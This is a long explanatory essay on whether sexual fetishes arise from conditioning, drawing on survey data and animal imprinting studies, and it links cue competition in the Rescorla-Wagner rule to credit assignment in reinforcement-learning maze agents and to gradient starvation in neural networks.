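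## Do the fetishes people have come from conditioning?

Conditioning may well have produced some human fetishes, but nobody has shown how many. In laboratory experiments with people, sexual reward has had little effect so far, and these experiments don't show where anyone's existing interests came from. To find out, researchers have looked at which fetishes are common, when people first notice them, and whether people with a fetish had different experiences from people without one.

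### How common fetishes are

In a survey of 10,044 Czech adults, about one man in ten and one woman in forty reported a clear preference for a fetish. The survey, published as *The Prevalence of Paraphilic Interests in the Czech Population* (Bártová, Androvičová and colleagues, 2020), described fetishism to participants as relying on an inanimate object for sexual arousal and gratification, with latex, leather, rubber, shoes and underwear as examples.

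| Answer about fetishism | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preference (top two points of a five-point scale) | 10.1% | 2.4% |
| Weaker preference | 25.9% | 10.6% |
| Finds the idea highly arousing | 15.4% | 4.2% |
| Fantasies at least once a week | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| Ten or more experiences in a lifetime | 9.9% | 3.0% |

These figures describe interests, not disorders. Only 10.8% of the people with a clear preference had ever talked to a health professional about their sexual preferences, and the World Health Organization has removed fetishism from its list of disorders.

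Estimates of how common fetishes are depend heavily on the question asked. Bártová and colleagues cite a German survey of men aged 40 to 79 in which 30% reported fetishistic daydreams. The sex difference also varies. Lehmiller notes in *Kink & BDSM* that women in a Quebec survey reported fetishism more often than men did. Cantor (2012), in *Is Homosexuality a Paraphilia?*, suggests that the prevalence of paraphilias, the clinical term for unusual sexual interests, may be unknowable. Stigma discourages people from admitting to them, and some people try an activity without having a lasting preference for it.

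### Why feet and not noses?

It is easier to find out which fetishes are most common. *Relative prevalence of different fetishes* (Scorolli, Ghirlanda and colleagues, 2007) examined 381 online discussion groups with an estimated 5,000 or more participants. Body parts and features accounted for 33% of the preferences, objects usually associated with the body for 30%, and objects unrelated to the body for 5%. The rest concerned behaviour. Feet and the things people wear on them were the most common target.

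Feet accounted for about 47% of the body-part category, according to the Amsterdam psychology magazine Spiegeloog. Abrahams reports in *sexual fetish research shows there are few limits to erotic desire*, a newspaper column about the study, that the bottom of the list was nails, noses, ears, necks and, last, body odour.

These are shares of online activity, not of the population. Smells are harder to post than pictures of feet, which may partly explain why body odour came last. But an interest in feet is also fairly common outside such groups. Lehmiller (2026) reports in *How Feet Became A Popular Fetish* that one in seven of more than 4,000 adults had fantasised about feet or toes. Clothing is popular too. *Sensual, Erotic, and Sexual Behaviors of Women from the "Kink" Community* describes a survey in which 1,192 women said that an object or body part had aroused them. Of these women, 76%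 chose clothing, 62% specific body parts and 57% fabrics such as leather or rubber.

If simply accompanying sexual reward made a thing attractive, noses, ears, pillows, sheets and ceilings should be more common fetishes, since they are in view during most sexual encounters. Contingency, or how well a thing predicts sexual reward, explains some of why they aren't. People see pillows every night and noses all day, usually without anything sexual happening, so neither predicts it well. Adults see other people's underwear mostly in sexual situations, so underwear is a better predictor. Latex clothing is rare in daily life, and someone who encounters it may well do so in a sexual context.

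Shoes are harder to explain this way, because they are about as common in daily life as noses. Some kinds might still work as cues. High heels, for instance, are worn mostly by adult women, so they could signal a potential partner even though they rarely signal sex.

Noticeability might also help explain which fetishes are common. Wilson (2012) suggests in *Whatever Turns You On* that shoe fetishes outnumber hat fetishes because a crawling infant sees more shoes than hats. But infants also see a lot of carpet and table legs, and few people have fetishes for those, so this can't be the whole explanation. Wilson's explanation also requires the learning to happen years before most people remember any interest.

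Resemblance is another possible explanation, since the quail that copulated with terrycloth had mostly learned to do so when the cloth first appeared with a female's head. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes a similar argument about people in *Highlights From The Comments On Fetishes*. Steven Byrnes had proposed that any bodily arousal can feed into sexual arousal, which might explain interests such as spanking. Alexander objects that stubbing a toe and touching a hot stove are also very arousing in this sense, but almost nobody has a fetish for either. He thinks fetishes form around things that resemble sex in some way. Spanking, unlike stubbing a toe, involves another person and rhythmic pressure near the genitals.

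This fits the examples, but almost anything resembles sex in some respect. Without a measure of resemblance, it is too easy to find a similarity once we know a fetish is common. Researchers could have people rate many objects for how much they resemble a partner, how noticeable they are, and how often they appear in sexual and nonsexual situations. The theory would be better supported if those ratings predicted which fetishes are common.

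An innate readiness to learn about human bodies would explain why fetishes for feet are more common than fetishes for furniture. It might also explain fetishes for clothing, which takes on the shape and smell of a body. But it would not explain why feet are a more common fetish than noses, so there must be at least one other influence.

### What people remember

*If the shoe fits …* (Weinberg, Williams and Calhan, 1995) surveyed 262 members of an organisation for gay and bisexual men with a foot fetish. The sample is unusually useful because most earlier work described patients. The men reported learning experiences that occurred around puberty and were mostly positive.

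Some of the men's answers are also evidence about whether they wanted the object for itself or as a signal. More than 60% of those attracted to shoes had no interest in an unworn pair, and about three-quarters said that the wearer's attributes mattered too. For most of them, the shoe had evidently not replaced the person, so a male quail that copulates with cloth while ignoring a female is a poor model of their interest.

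Gosselin and Wilson studied mostly English men with interests in rubber, leather and other materials or activities, whom they contacted through special-interest sources. Their 1980 book concluded that such interests are largely the reaction of a shy and over-sensitive child to a restrictive sexual upbringing. Kirkus Reviews found the study unconvincing and remarked on how much trouble the two psychologists had finding ordinary men for comparison. Weinberg and colleagues found that restrictive upbringing and social isolation were uncommon among the men in their sample. A minority of respondents fitted the personality profile that earlier researchers had proposed, but fetishism was no more important in their lives than in those of the others.

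People who can name a formative event did not necessarily acquire their fetish through conditioning. In *An Exploratory Study of Adult Baby-Diaper Lovers' Characteristics*, about half of a group of Italian adults with an interest in diapers linked the start of that interest to an event. Roughly 16% named a physical problem such as bed-wetting, and 32% named a psychological event such as losing a parent or being humiliated. Neither category involves sexual reward. If these memories are accurate, they are at least as much evidence against sexual conditioning as for it.

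The age at which interests begin also varies. The Italian participants reported having their first fantasies between the ages of 3 and 30, with an average just under 12. Cantor concludes that paraphilias generally begin in childhood, and notes that many adults recall an early event after which their fascination persisted. He cites the foot fetish research in support, although Weinberg and colleagues place the learning around puberty. The difference matters because an interest that precedes any sexual experience cannot result from sexual reward.

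Memories of this kind are weak evidence of conditioning. An adult with an interest in shoes has a reason to search their memory for early experiences with shoes, while someone without that interest may have forgotten a similar event. The interest may also have come first. A child already fascinated by shoes will pay more attention to them and may later remember one occasion as the cause.

Without a comparison group, even perfect memories could not show whether an experience caused a fetish. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 men have a fetish, and that 50 of them had an experience that seems to have started it. If 450 of the other 900 men had a similar experience, then 10% of the men who had the experience developed a fetish, and so did 10% of the men who didn't. The experience made no difference, even though half the men with a fetish could truthfully describe it. For the same reason, Kippin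 included a group of rats for which almond predicted nothing.

Alexander describes one survey that does make such a comparison. In data from Aella, who runs surveys on fetishes, people who reported childhood spankings also rated spanking as more erotic. The simplest explanation is that the spankings caused the interest. But people with the interest may be more likely to remember being spanked, and parents who share it may be more likely both to spank and to pass on a genetic tendency. Aella also found some evidence against a causal effect. Spanking was more common in the past, so if it causes the interest, people with the interest should be older on average, but Aella found no such difference. Alexander notes that fetishes in general used to be less common, which could have hidden an age difference.

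### Is there an early window?

Some researchers think that people are especially open to acquiring sexual interests early in life. One proposed mechanism is sexual imprinting, in which a young animal learns from those around it what a mate should be like. *An Evolutionary Psychological Approach Toward BDSM Interest and Behavior* argues that imprinting is separate from sexual conditioning because it takes place in early childhood and needs no sexual stimulus, whereas conditioning requires sexual pleasure. Quintana and colleagues instead propose that preferences become fixed during a critical period around a person's first experiences of sexual reward. They call this a form of imprinting, but under the first paper's distinction it is conditioning because it depends on sexual reward.

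The clearest evidence for imprinting in mammals comes from farm animals. Kendrick and others had sheep raise young goats and goats raise young sheep, while letting the young animals meet their own species as they grew up. As adults, both sexes socialised and mated more often with the species that had raised them. Animals raised by their own species chose only their own species. Quintana and colleagues report that the effect was stronger and lasted longer in males.

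The rat pups that experimenters stroked on lemon-scented bedding are an intermediate case, because the odour accompanied a nonsexual reward. Both experiments show that experience long before sexual maturity can influence the choice of a mate. Neither shows that there is a sensitive period, because that would require giving older animals the same experience and finding a smaller effect. Adults can also learn, since the quail that copulated with cloth had mated before their training began. In some birds raised by another species, the early preference can shift when they first court or breed with their own kind. *An Evolutionary Psychological Approach* notes that nobody has documented a sensitive period for sexual conditioning in people.

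#### Younger siblings as a natural experiment

*Exposure to mother's pregnancy and lactation in infancy* (Enquist, Aronsson and colleagues, 2011) looked for human imprinting without relying on memories of a formative event. Children with a younger sibling usually see their mother pregnant and breastfeeding, unlike only children. According to Fatherly's *Laws of Attraction*, the researchers recruited 2,082 people from online groups for adults attracted to pregnancy or lactation and asked about their siblings. Having a younger sibling and spending much time with the mother before the age of five were both associated with the attraction. The pattern also held for women attracted to pregnant women.

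The participants had many more younger siblings than older ones, though chance alone should produce about equal numbers. But Alexander noticed the same imbalance among readers of his blog, so perhaps eldest children are more likely to join unusual online communities. In *A Critical Period For Lactation Fetishes*, he tested this by surveying those readers. For comparison, he used interests such as latex and feet, on which having a younger sibling should have no special effect.

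For all seven interests, eldest children outnumbered youngest children, but the imbalance was statistically significant only for lactation (p = 0.01). This is at most weak support for imprinting, because the usual correction for seven tests requires a p-value below about 0.007. Alexander then compared people who had a sibling less than five years younger with people who had no siblings. If seeing a mother breastfeed a baby creates an interest in lactation, the interest should be rarer among only children, but there was no difference.

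This comparison is better than the original because it separates having a younger sibling from not having an older one. It does not rule out imprinting, since the readers of one blog are an unusual group and a modest effect on a rare interest is easy to miss. But the sibling data no longer provide much support for a window.

#### Why only some people?

Even if there is an early window, it leaves most of the variation unexplained. In *More Thoughts On Critical Windows*, Alexander compares childhood to the start of training an AI system, when engineers let each example change the system more than they do later. A single event could then have a lasting effect on a child that it would not have on an adult. His example is a cousin who bit into a cherry tomato that burst, and who still refuses tomatoes in his thirties. He concedes that this does not explain why most people with a similar experience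 are unaffected. Nearly every child sees attractive cartoon animals, but few grow up with a sexual interest in them.

Part of the answer could be that some people are generally more susceptible to developing unusual interests. In the Czech survey, 31.3% of men reported at least one of 13 unusual interests, and 15.5% reported more than one, so about half of the men with one interest also had another. The survey's percentages imply that only about a quarter would if the interests were statistically independent. This clustering is hard to explain if each interest comes from a separate accident, though some of the interests overlap in content and some participants may have been more willing to report theirs.

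Susceptibility might also differ between the sexes. Men reported fetishism about four times as often as women in the Czech survey, and imprinting was stronger in male sheep and goats. But conditioning is not consistently stronger in males. Female rats learn partner preferences too, and in the experiment with cartoon faces only the women developed a genital response. Bártová and colleagues list other possible reasons for the human difference, including men's stronger average sex drive and greater vulnerability to disturbances in early development.

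### Other explanations

The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran proposed that foot fetishes are so common because of how the brain maps the body. In the strip of cortex that receives sensations from the skin, the area for the feet lies next to the area for the genitals, and he thought signals might cross from one to the other. Turnbull and others later asked about 800 people how erotic they found touch on different parts of the body, and the answers did not show the link between feet and genitals that this theory predicts.

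The theory would be incomplete even if the link existed. It concerns sensations in a person's own feet, whereas a foot fetish is usually an attraction to someone else's. Spiegeloog mentions another hypothesis that might explain this attraction, which is that people are aroused by seeing the parts of a partner's body that they enjoy having touched on their own. But neither idea applies to rubber or underwear. Women also have the same neighbouring brain areas as men, so the theory doesn't explain any difference between the sexes in how common foot fetishes are.

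Brain disorders sometimes affect fetishes. In one well-known case, surgery for epilepsy ended a man's long-standing fetish for safety pins. This shows that the fetish depended on brain activity that the surgery disrupted, but a learned association would also depend on the brain, so the case doesn't rule out conditioning.

Prenatal development might make some men more susceptible. Wilson describes a 2008 study by Rahman and Symeonides in which men with more unusual fantasies had more older brothers than other heterosexual men, were more often left-handed and had finger proportions more typical of women. Wilson suggests that these men may have been exposed to less testosterone before birth. Gay men also have more older brothers on average, but Cantor argues that this effect is specific to homosexuality, not paraphilias.

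The two conclusions conflict, but neither is specifically about fetishes for objects. Rahman and Symeonides used a score that combined impersonal and sadomasochistic fantasies, and most of the studies Cantor reviewed concerned other interests, such as exhibitionism. Alexander's readers with fetishes were more often the eldest child, the opposite of what Rahman and Symeonides would predict, but so were his readers in general. Twin studies would be more informative about genetic influence. If genes matter, identical twins should share a fetish more often than fraternal twins. Identical twins might instead share only a susceptibility and develop different fetishes, which would suggest that genes affect how readily people acquire a fetish and that experience determines its object.

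Finally, objects have social meanings that people can learn without any sexual reward. The men in Weinberg's sample tended to associate boots with dominant men and sneakers with young gay men. Someone attracted to dominant men could come to like boots because of that association. Most people learn from advertising and films that lingerie is sexy long before they encounter it with a partner.

If fetishes come from conditioning, they should change with fashion and culture. *Sexual desire for non-normative sexual behaviors*, a 2024 study, found more interest in foot fetishism among millennials than among the generation after them. This is only weak evidence of a cultural change, because the younger group's interest might still grow with age.

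Social meaning and conditioning are hard to tell apart because culture also determines which objects accompany sexual reward. If boots went out of fashion and boot fetishes declined, the cause might be that people stopped associating boots with dominance, or that fewer people wore them during sex. Alexander accepts that something like conditioning could make lingerie attractive, since it is closely connected with sex. It is much less clear why a few people cannot become aroused unless their partner is dressed entirely in black leather, when millions of others have seen the same films and learned the same meanings.

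## When several cues accompany a reward, which one gets the credit?

When a male rat mates with an almond-scented female, he experiences many things along with the reward, including the almond scent, the female's own smell, the sight of her, and the feel of a particular chamber's floor. Any of these could become a cue for sex. Psychologists have a mathematical rule for how such cues compete, and a closely related rule describes how some AI agents come to pursue one feature of their goal more than another.

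Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, explain that Leon Kamin's discovery of blocking in rats ruled out the early assumption that an animal learns about any cue that comes close enough in time to an important event. When a second cue was added to one that already predicted the outcome, the rats did not learn about the added cue, even though it came just as close to the outcome. Later experiments showed that learning about the added cue returned if the size or kind of the outcome changed. Learning apparently requires an outcome that is at least partly unexpected.

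### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972, the psychologists Rescorla and Wagner put this idea into an equation. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

- V is the strength of one cue, and ΔV is the change in it.
- α is the cue's salience, or how noticeable it is.
- β is a learning rate that depends on the reward.
- λ is the size of the reward.
- ΣV is the reward that the animal predicted, which is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present.

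The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the actual and the predicted reward. Since every cue contributes to the prediction, a strong cue leaves a smaller error to drive learning about the others.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule is also gradient descent, a basic method in machine learning, applied to a linear predictor. Suppose a program predicts a reward by multiplying each cue's intensity x by an adjustable weight w and adding the results. Half the squared error of its prediction is ½(λ − Σwx)². The slope of this error with respect to one weight is −x(λ − Σwx), so a small step downhill changes the weight by βx(λ − Σwx). The cue contributes V = wx to the prediction, so V changes by βx²(λ − ΣV), which is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with x² as the salience.

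Since 1960, engineers had known the same procedure as the Widrow-Hoff or least-mean-squares rule. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) credits Sutton and Barto with pointing out the connection in 1981. Sutton and Barto then extended the rule to events that unfold in real time, and Dudhabhate and Costa call the result a cornerstone of several modern AI algorithms. If animals and trained agents divide credit in similar ways, this is partly because researchers based the agents' learning methods on theories of animal learning.

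### Almond against the natural smell of a female

Take a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 1, and give the natural smell of a receptive female a salience of 0.3 and almond a salience of 0.1. These values are only illustrative. If a male always meets the two smells together, their strengths grow like this:

| After trial | Natural smell | Almond | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
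| 2 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Many | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

On its own, almond would eventually have reached a strength of 1. It stops at 0.25 because the natural smell gets three-quarters of the credit, an effect called overshadowing.

The rule also accounts for Kippin's random group, the males that smelled almond equally often on females that would mate and females that would not. The natural smell of a receptive female predicted mating better than almond did, so with enough training the rule gives all the strength to that smell and none to almond.

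Suppose that a male first has one rewarded experience with an unscented female. The natural smell then starts the almond training at 0.3, which leaves only 0.7 for the two smells to share. They share it in the same three-to-one ratio, so almond ends at 0.175. Both females in the final test have the natural smell, so the scented female's advantage equals almond's strength. According to the rule, one earlier experience reduces this advantage by 30% and five reduce it by 83%.

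In the rats, one earlier ejaculation with an unscented female seemed to remove the preference completely, though the experiment could hardly have distinguished a complete loss from a 30% loss. If the loss was complete, the rule with these values predicts too small a loss.

Giving the natural smell a salience of 0.9 would make it hard to explain why males with no earlier experience learn to prefer almond at all, because the natural smell would overshadow almond and leave it with a strength of 0.1. A salience that high would otherwise seem to solve the problem, since a single earlier experience would reduce almond's strength by 90%.

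So a larger effect of the first experience is not enough to explain the results unless something else protects learning about almond in inexperienced males. Perhaps the first reward determines which features a male pays attention to afterwards, and almond is one of them only if his first partner smelled of it. Quintana Zunino's reversed experiment counts against a strong version of this idea, since males whose first partner was scented still came to prefer unscented females after ten sessions with them.

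### Learning when there is no gap

The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain latent inhibition. When a rat first smells almond on a gauze pad, he predicts no reward and gets none. Under the rule, he learns only when the reward differs from his prediction, so five such exposures should leave him as ready to learn about almond as before.

Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, describes an alternative called the Kalman filter, in which the animal also tracks how uncertain it is about each cue. It learns faster about cues when it is more uncertain about them. Each encounter with a cue reduces that uncertainty, even if no reward follows, so the animal learns more slowly about familiar cues.

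The next table compares almond's strength in the two models after long training with both smells together. The Kalman filter figures assume that the animal starts out equally uncertain about both smells, that the reward varies from trial to trial by as much as this initial uncertainty, and that the associations do not drift.

| Earlier experience | Rescorla-Wagner | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 |
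| One reward with the natural smell alone | 0.175 | 0.33 |
| Five rewards with the natural smell alone | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| One exposure to almond alone | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Five exposures to almond alone | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The Kalman filter produces latent inhibition, but under these assumptions an earlier reward with the natural smell weakens the preference exactly as much as an earlier exposure to almond. In the rats, one earlier ejaculation appeared to remove the preference, while one exposure to almond did not. Neither model predicts both results, but the rat evidence is too weak to reject either model for this reason alone.

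In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the proportion of strength that a cue loses to blocking depends on what the animal learned about the earlier cue, not on how noticeable the new cue is. A more noticeable almond smell would end up stronger, but after one earlier experience it would still lose 30% of its strength. Under this rule, salience therefore doesn't easily explain why an object with a stuffed female head was not blocked in the quail.

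In other theories, attention to a cue can change with experience. *PALMS* (2026), which presents a program for simulating such theories, compares the Rescorla-Wagner rule with an extended version of Mackintosh's rule. In its simulations, making the added cue more salient appeared to reduce blocking. This matches the direction of the quail result, but a head may also matter because it resembles the rest of the female, and salience alone does not capture that resemblance.

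There is direct evidence that rat brains use something like the prediction error. Many dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is unexpected and do not change their firing when it is fully expected. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment by Steinberg and others in which artificially activating these neurons in rats restored learning that blocking would normally have prevented. It is less clear that male rats depend on this signal when they learn sexual preferences, since the dopamine blocker flupenthixol did not stop them from learning to prefer almond.

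### Agents that learn one goal after another

Brown and Young's maze agents faced a similar ambiguity. Each goal object had a colour and a shape, and an agent that always found a red cross would earn the same reward whether it was looking for red things or for crosses. Brown and Young used three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), and trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black goal. This added 96 agents with two stages of training, for a total of 108.

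To find out what the agents had learned to pursue, Brown and Young put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 moves. They used 24 objects, including some with a new colour or shape, and tested each agent on all 276 pairs, with 100 mazes per pair.

To check that the agents were not choosing erratically, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, like a chess rating. They calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time. This figure comes from a larger set of about 300 agents, including some trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. It shows that an agent's choices were consistent with each other, but not that they could be predicted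 from its training.

Among the 108 agents, shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents whose goal was a cross later pursued crosses especially strongly. Black had the least influence of any feature, probably because the maze walls were also black. There were exceptions, such as the agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

What agents learned in the first stage often lasted through the second. One agent, trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross, learned to pursue crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. The second stage contained no blue objects or diamonds, so the agent had no chance to learn to ignore them.

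When the two goals shared a feature, the agents showed something much like blocking. An agent that had learned to find a red diamond and then trained on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. In Brown and Young's learning curves, agents often did worse for a while when the goal changed, but some did not, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. This suggests that the agents learned little about the cross because going to red objects earned them most of the reward from the start.

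### Why the update is a projection

Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. It describes each object with a list φ of ones and zeros that records its colour and shape. The agent has a list w of ten hidden numbers, which training changes. A table S, the salience matrix, links the two and is the same for every agent. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

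and, when it is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

Training in the model increases J = p + τh(p), where p is the chance of reaching the goal and τ sets how much the entropy, h(p), counts. The entropy is largest when the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail. Without the entropy term, the value of the goal would keep growing as long as training continued.

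The direction in which training changes w follows from the chain rule:

1. The slope of J with respect to p is 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p). Since log((1 − p)/p) equals −v, this is 1 − τv.
2. The slope of p with respect to v is p(1 − p).
3. The slope of v with respect to w is Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped.
4. The product is (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ.

Every step is therefore along the same line, Sᵀφ, and the steps stop when v reaches 1/τ. Moving w along this line until it reaches that point gives

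w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

All the lists w that give the goal a value of 1/τ form a flat surface called a hyperplane. The formula projects w onto that surface, which means it moves w to the nearest point on it. A second stage of training starts with the w from the first stage and projects it onto the hyperplane for the new goal.

The term 1/τ − v_old plays the same role as the gap in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. It is the difference between a target and the combined value of all the goal's features, so a feature that already has a high value leaves less for the others to gain. Theories of conditioning partly inspired the model, so the resemblance between the equations is unsurprising. Brown and Young also measured this kind of competition in the agents themselves, separately from the model, which is better evidence.

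The salience matrix S determines how the features divide the gap. Multiplying S by Sᵀ gives a table whose diagonal entries act as a separate learning rate for each feature. Brown and Young's fitted values are 8.9 for crosses, about 6.1 for pluses and rings, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black.

To apply these numbers to the red diamond and the red cross, we set the target value to 1, start all features at zero, and ignore the off-diagonal entries. Red and diamond divide the first gap in the ratio 4.5 to 3.5, and red and cross divide whatever gap there is for the red cross in the ratio 4.5 to 8.9.

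| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.66 |

The third row reproduces the main findings. The diamond keeps its value through the second stage, red gains value, and the cross ends with less than half the value it would have had without the first stage. The row also explains why the red diamond agent favoured red even though agents usually favour shape, since the diamond is the least salient of the trained shapes.

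Blocking is incomplete here because red was never the only cue for a goal. In Kamin's experiments, the first cue came alone and could become a perfect predictor. Every object in these mazes has both a colour and a shape, so some of the credit for the first goal went to the diamond, and red predicted less than the goal's full value once the diamond disappeared.

The off-diagonal entries describe what Brown and Young call feature confusion. Training on one feature can raise or lower the value of another the agent has not met, presumably depending on how similarly the network represents them. The fitted entry for circles and diamonds is positive, so training on a diamond also makes circles somewhat more attractive. The entry for crosses and rings is negative.

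### How well the model predicts, and where it falls short

Across all the agents, the model correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% when Brown and Young counted only tests in which the agent reached one of the two objects. They also compared versions of the model that left something out. Error is the average difference between the predicted and actual distributions of choices.

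| Version of the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Ignores feature confusion | 0.177 |
| Ignores all but the last stage | 0.204 |
| Guesses all outcomes equally often | 0.368 |

The first stage clearly matters, since forgetting it makes the predictions much worse, but knowing which stage came first adds almost nothing to them on average. In the worked example, the order changes the value of the cross from 0.29 to 0.66, but order has this effect only when two goals share a feature. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order for goals without a shared feature. They also suggest that the model may not fully capture order effects, so the comparison may understate them.

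As a more demanding test, Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, then tested it on agents with two. Its error was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for the version that accounts for only the last stage. Competition between features in the first stage therefore helps to predict what happens in the second.

All of this evidence comes from one type of network and one training algorithm, in one kind of maze. Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape over colour to convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. However, Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, and their agent favoured colour over shape. After they trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, it chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 tests.

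Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked into this result by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They first noticed that the original test favored the gem, because shrinking the image for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects to remove this advantage, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

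But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. Agents receive pictures as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either channel. An agent that used the green channel would later go to a green line, which could look like a preference for shape even though it was still following colour.

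Which channel an agent used depended partly on chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents identically except for the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training mazes. On a black background, about as many agents preferred a red line as preferred a green one, though many had no strong preference. In another group of 512, only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

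This is a problem for Brown and Young's individual examples, because they trained each agent with only one random seed. A second red diamond agent might have preferred diamonds. Brown and Young point out that their many combinations of goals serve much the same purpose as multiple seeds. This argument is reasonable for averages, such as the overall advantage of crosses, but much less so for any single agent.

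### Gradient starvation

Features also often compete in networks that learn to classify images. In one form of this competition, called *gradient starvation*, a feature that a network learns quickly prevents it from learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term and showed that frequent features can slow the learning of rarer ones.

Suppose a network must sort pictures into two classes. For each picture, it produces a number ŷ that should be positive for one class (y = +1) and negative for the other (y = −1). A standard measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is log(1 + e^(−yŷ)). In the simplest network, ŷ is a weighted sum of features, and gradient descent changes the weight of a feature x in proportion to

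x × y × (probability that the network gives to the wrong class)

The last term corresponds to the gap in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. At the start, the network gives each class a probability of one half. If an easy feature soon lets it classify a picture with 99% confidence, that picture's effect on all the weights becomes 50 times smaller. The network then learns very little more from the picture, even if its other features are just as informative.

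*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let s₁² be the strength of one feature in the training data and z₂ the network's response to another feature at the end of training. The first feature starves the second if

dz₂ / ds₁² < 0

so that making the first feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the second. The paper proves that this happens when one of two features is stronger and their learning is linked. The proof covers a simplified, very wide network with two classes, but the experiments use ordinary networks.

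In one of them, a network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. In training, most digits in one class were red and most in the other were green, and the test reversed this. The network got 91.1% of the training examples right but only 23.7% of the test examples, so it had relied on colour. However, the experimenters had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so shape matched the label only 75% of the time, while colour matched it 80% to 90% of the time in training. Colour was therefore both easier to learn and the better predictor, which makes it unclear why the network relied on it.

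A fairer comparison uses two features that predict equally well. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment in which each example combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so a network could use either half. Every network relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the photograph did not change the networks' answers, and neither making them larger nor training them in groups led them to use the photograph.

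The networks may still have learned something about the photographs. The 2026 work separates the learned weights into components and finds that the most important ones respond to the photograph. If this is right, the network learns the harder feature but does not use it in its final answer. Gershman describes a similar result in animals. Experimenters repeatedly presented the cue that had caused blocking, without reward, until the animal stopped responding to it. The animal then began to respond to the blocked cue. In both cases, a lack of response is weak evidence that no learning took place.

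This affects how easily engineers can correct the problem. *Gradient Starvation* proposes spectral decoupling, a method that penalises a network for very large outputs. This prevents the network from becoming extremely confident from one feature, so it continues to learn from the others. On the coloured digits, the method raised the test score from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73% that a network reached on digits without colour. The network still learned about colour, but it also learned about shape. However, the experimenters used the test conditions to choose the method's settings, which they could not have done without knowing which feature would fail.

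#### Does the gap cause the competition?

Qiao tested this in small networks with a memory that associates items as the network reads them. In one version, the memory changes according to the difference between what it predicts and what follows, and Qiao proves that this update is exactly the Rescorla-Wagner rule. In another version, the memory adds up which items occur together.

After training on a general memory task, the first version scored 0.26 on a test of blocking, where zero means no blocking, and the second scored 0.02. The standard attention in language models scored 0.006. Competition between cues seems to come from correcting errors, and not every system that learns associations has it. These results concern what a network remembers while reading one input. Language models may still show such competition during training, when gradient descent adjusts their weights.

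#### Which features are salient to a network?

In animal studies, we can easily use salience to explain away a failed prediction. If a rat learns less about almond than expected, we can always suppose that almond was less noticeable than we thought. Brown and Young's salience matrix has a similar weakness, because they calculated it from the choices it then helps to explain. But it also made good predictions for agents outside the data they fitted it to.

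Researchers can try to measure a feature's salience to a neural network before training begins. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that networks first learn the features that account for the most variation in the data. In a set of coloured digits, colour accounted for about 25% of the variation between images. A background or a colour fills much of an image, so networks may learn it early even if people consider it unimportant.

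Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They use the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how training a network on one example changes its output on others. They divide what the network can learn into features and calculate an eigenvalue for each. A misleading feature shared by most of the training data has one of the larger eigenvalues, and it still strongly influences the network after training. They proved this for linear networks and found a similar pattern in more complex ones.

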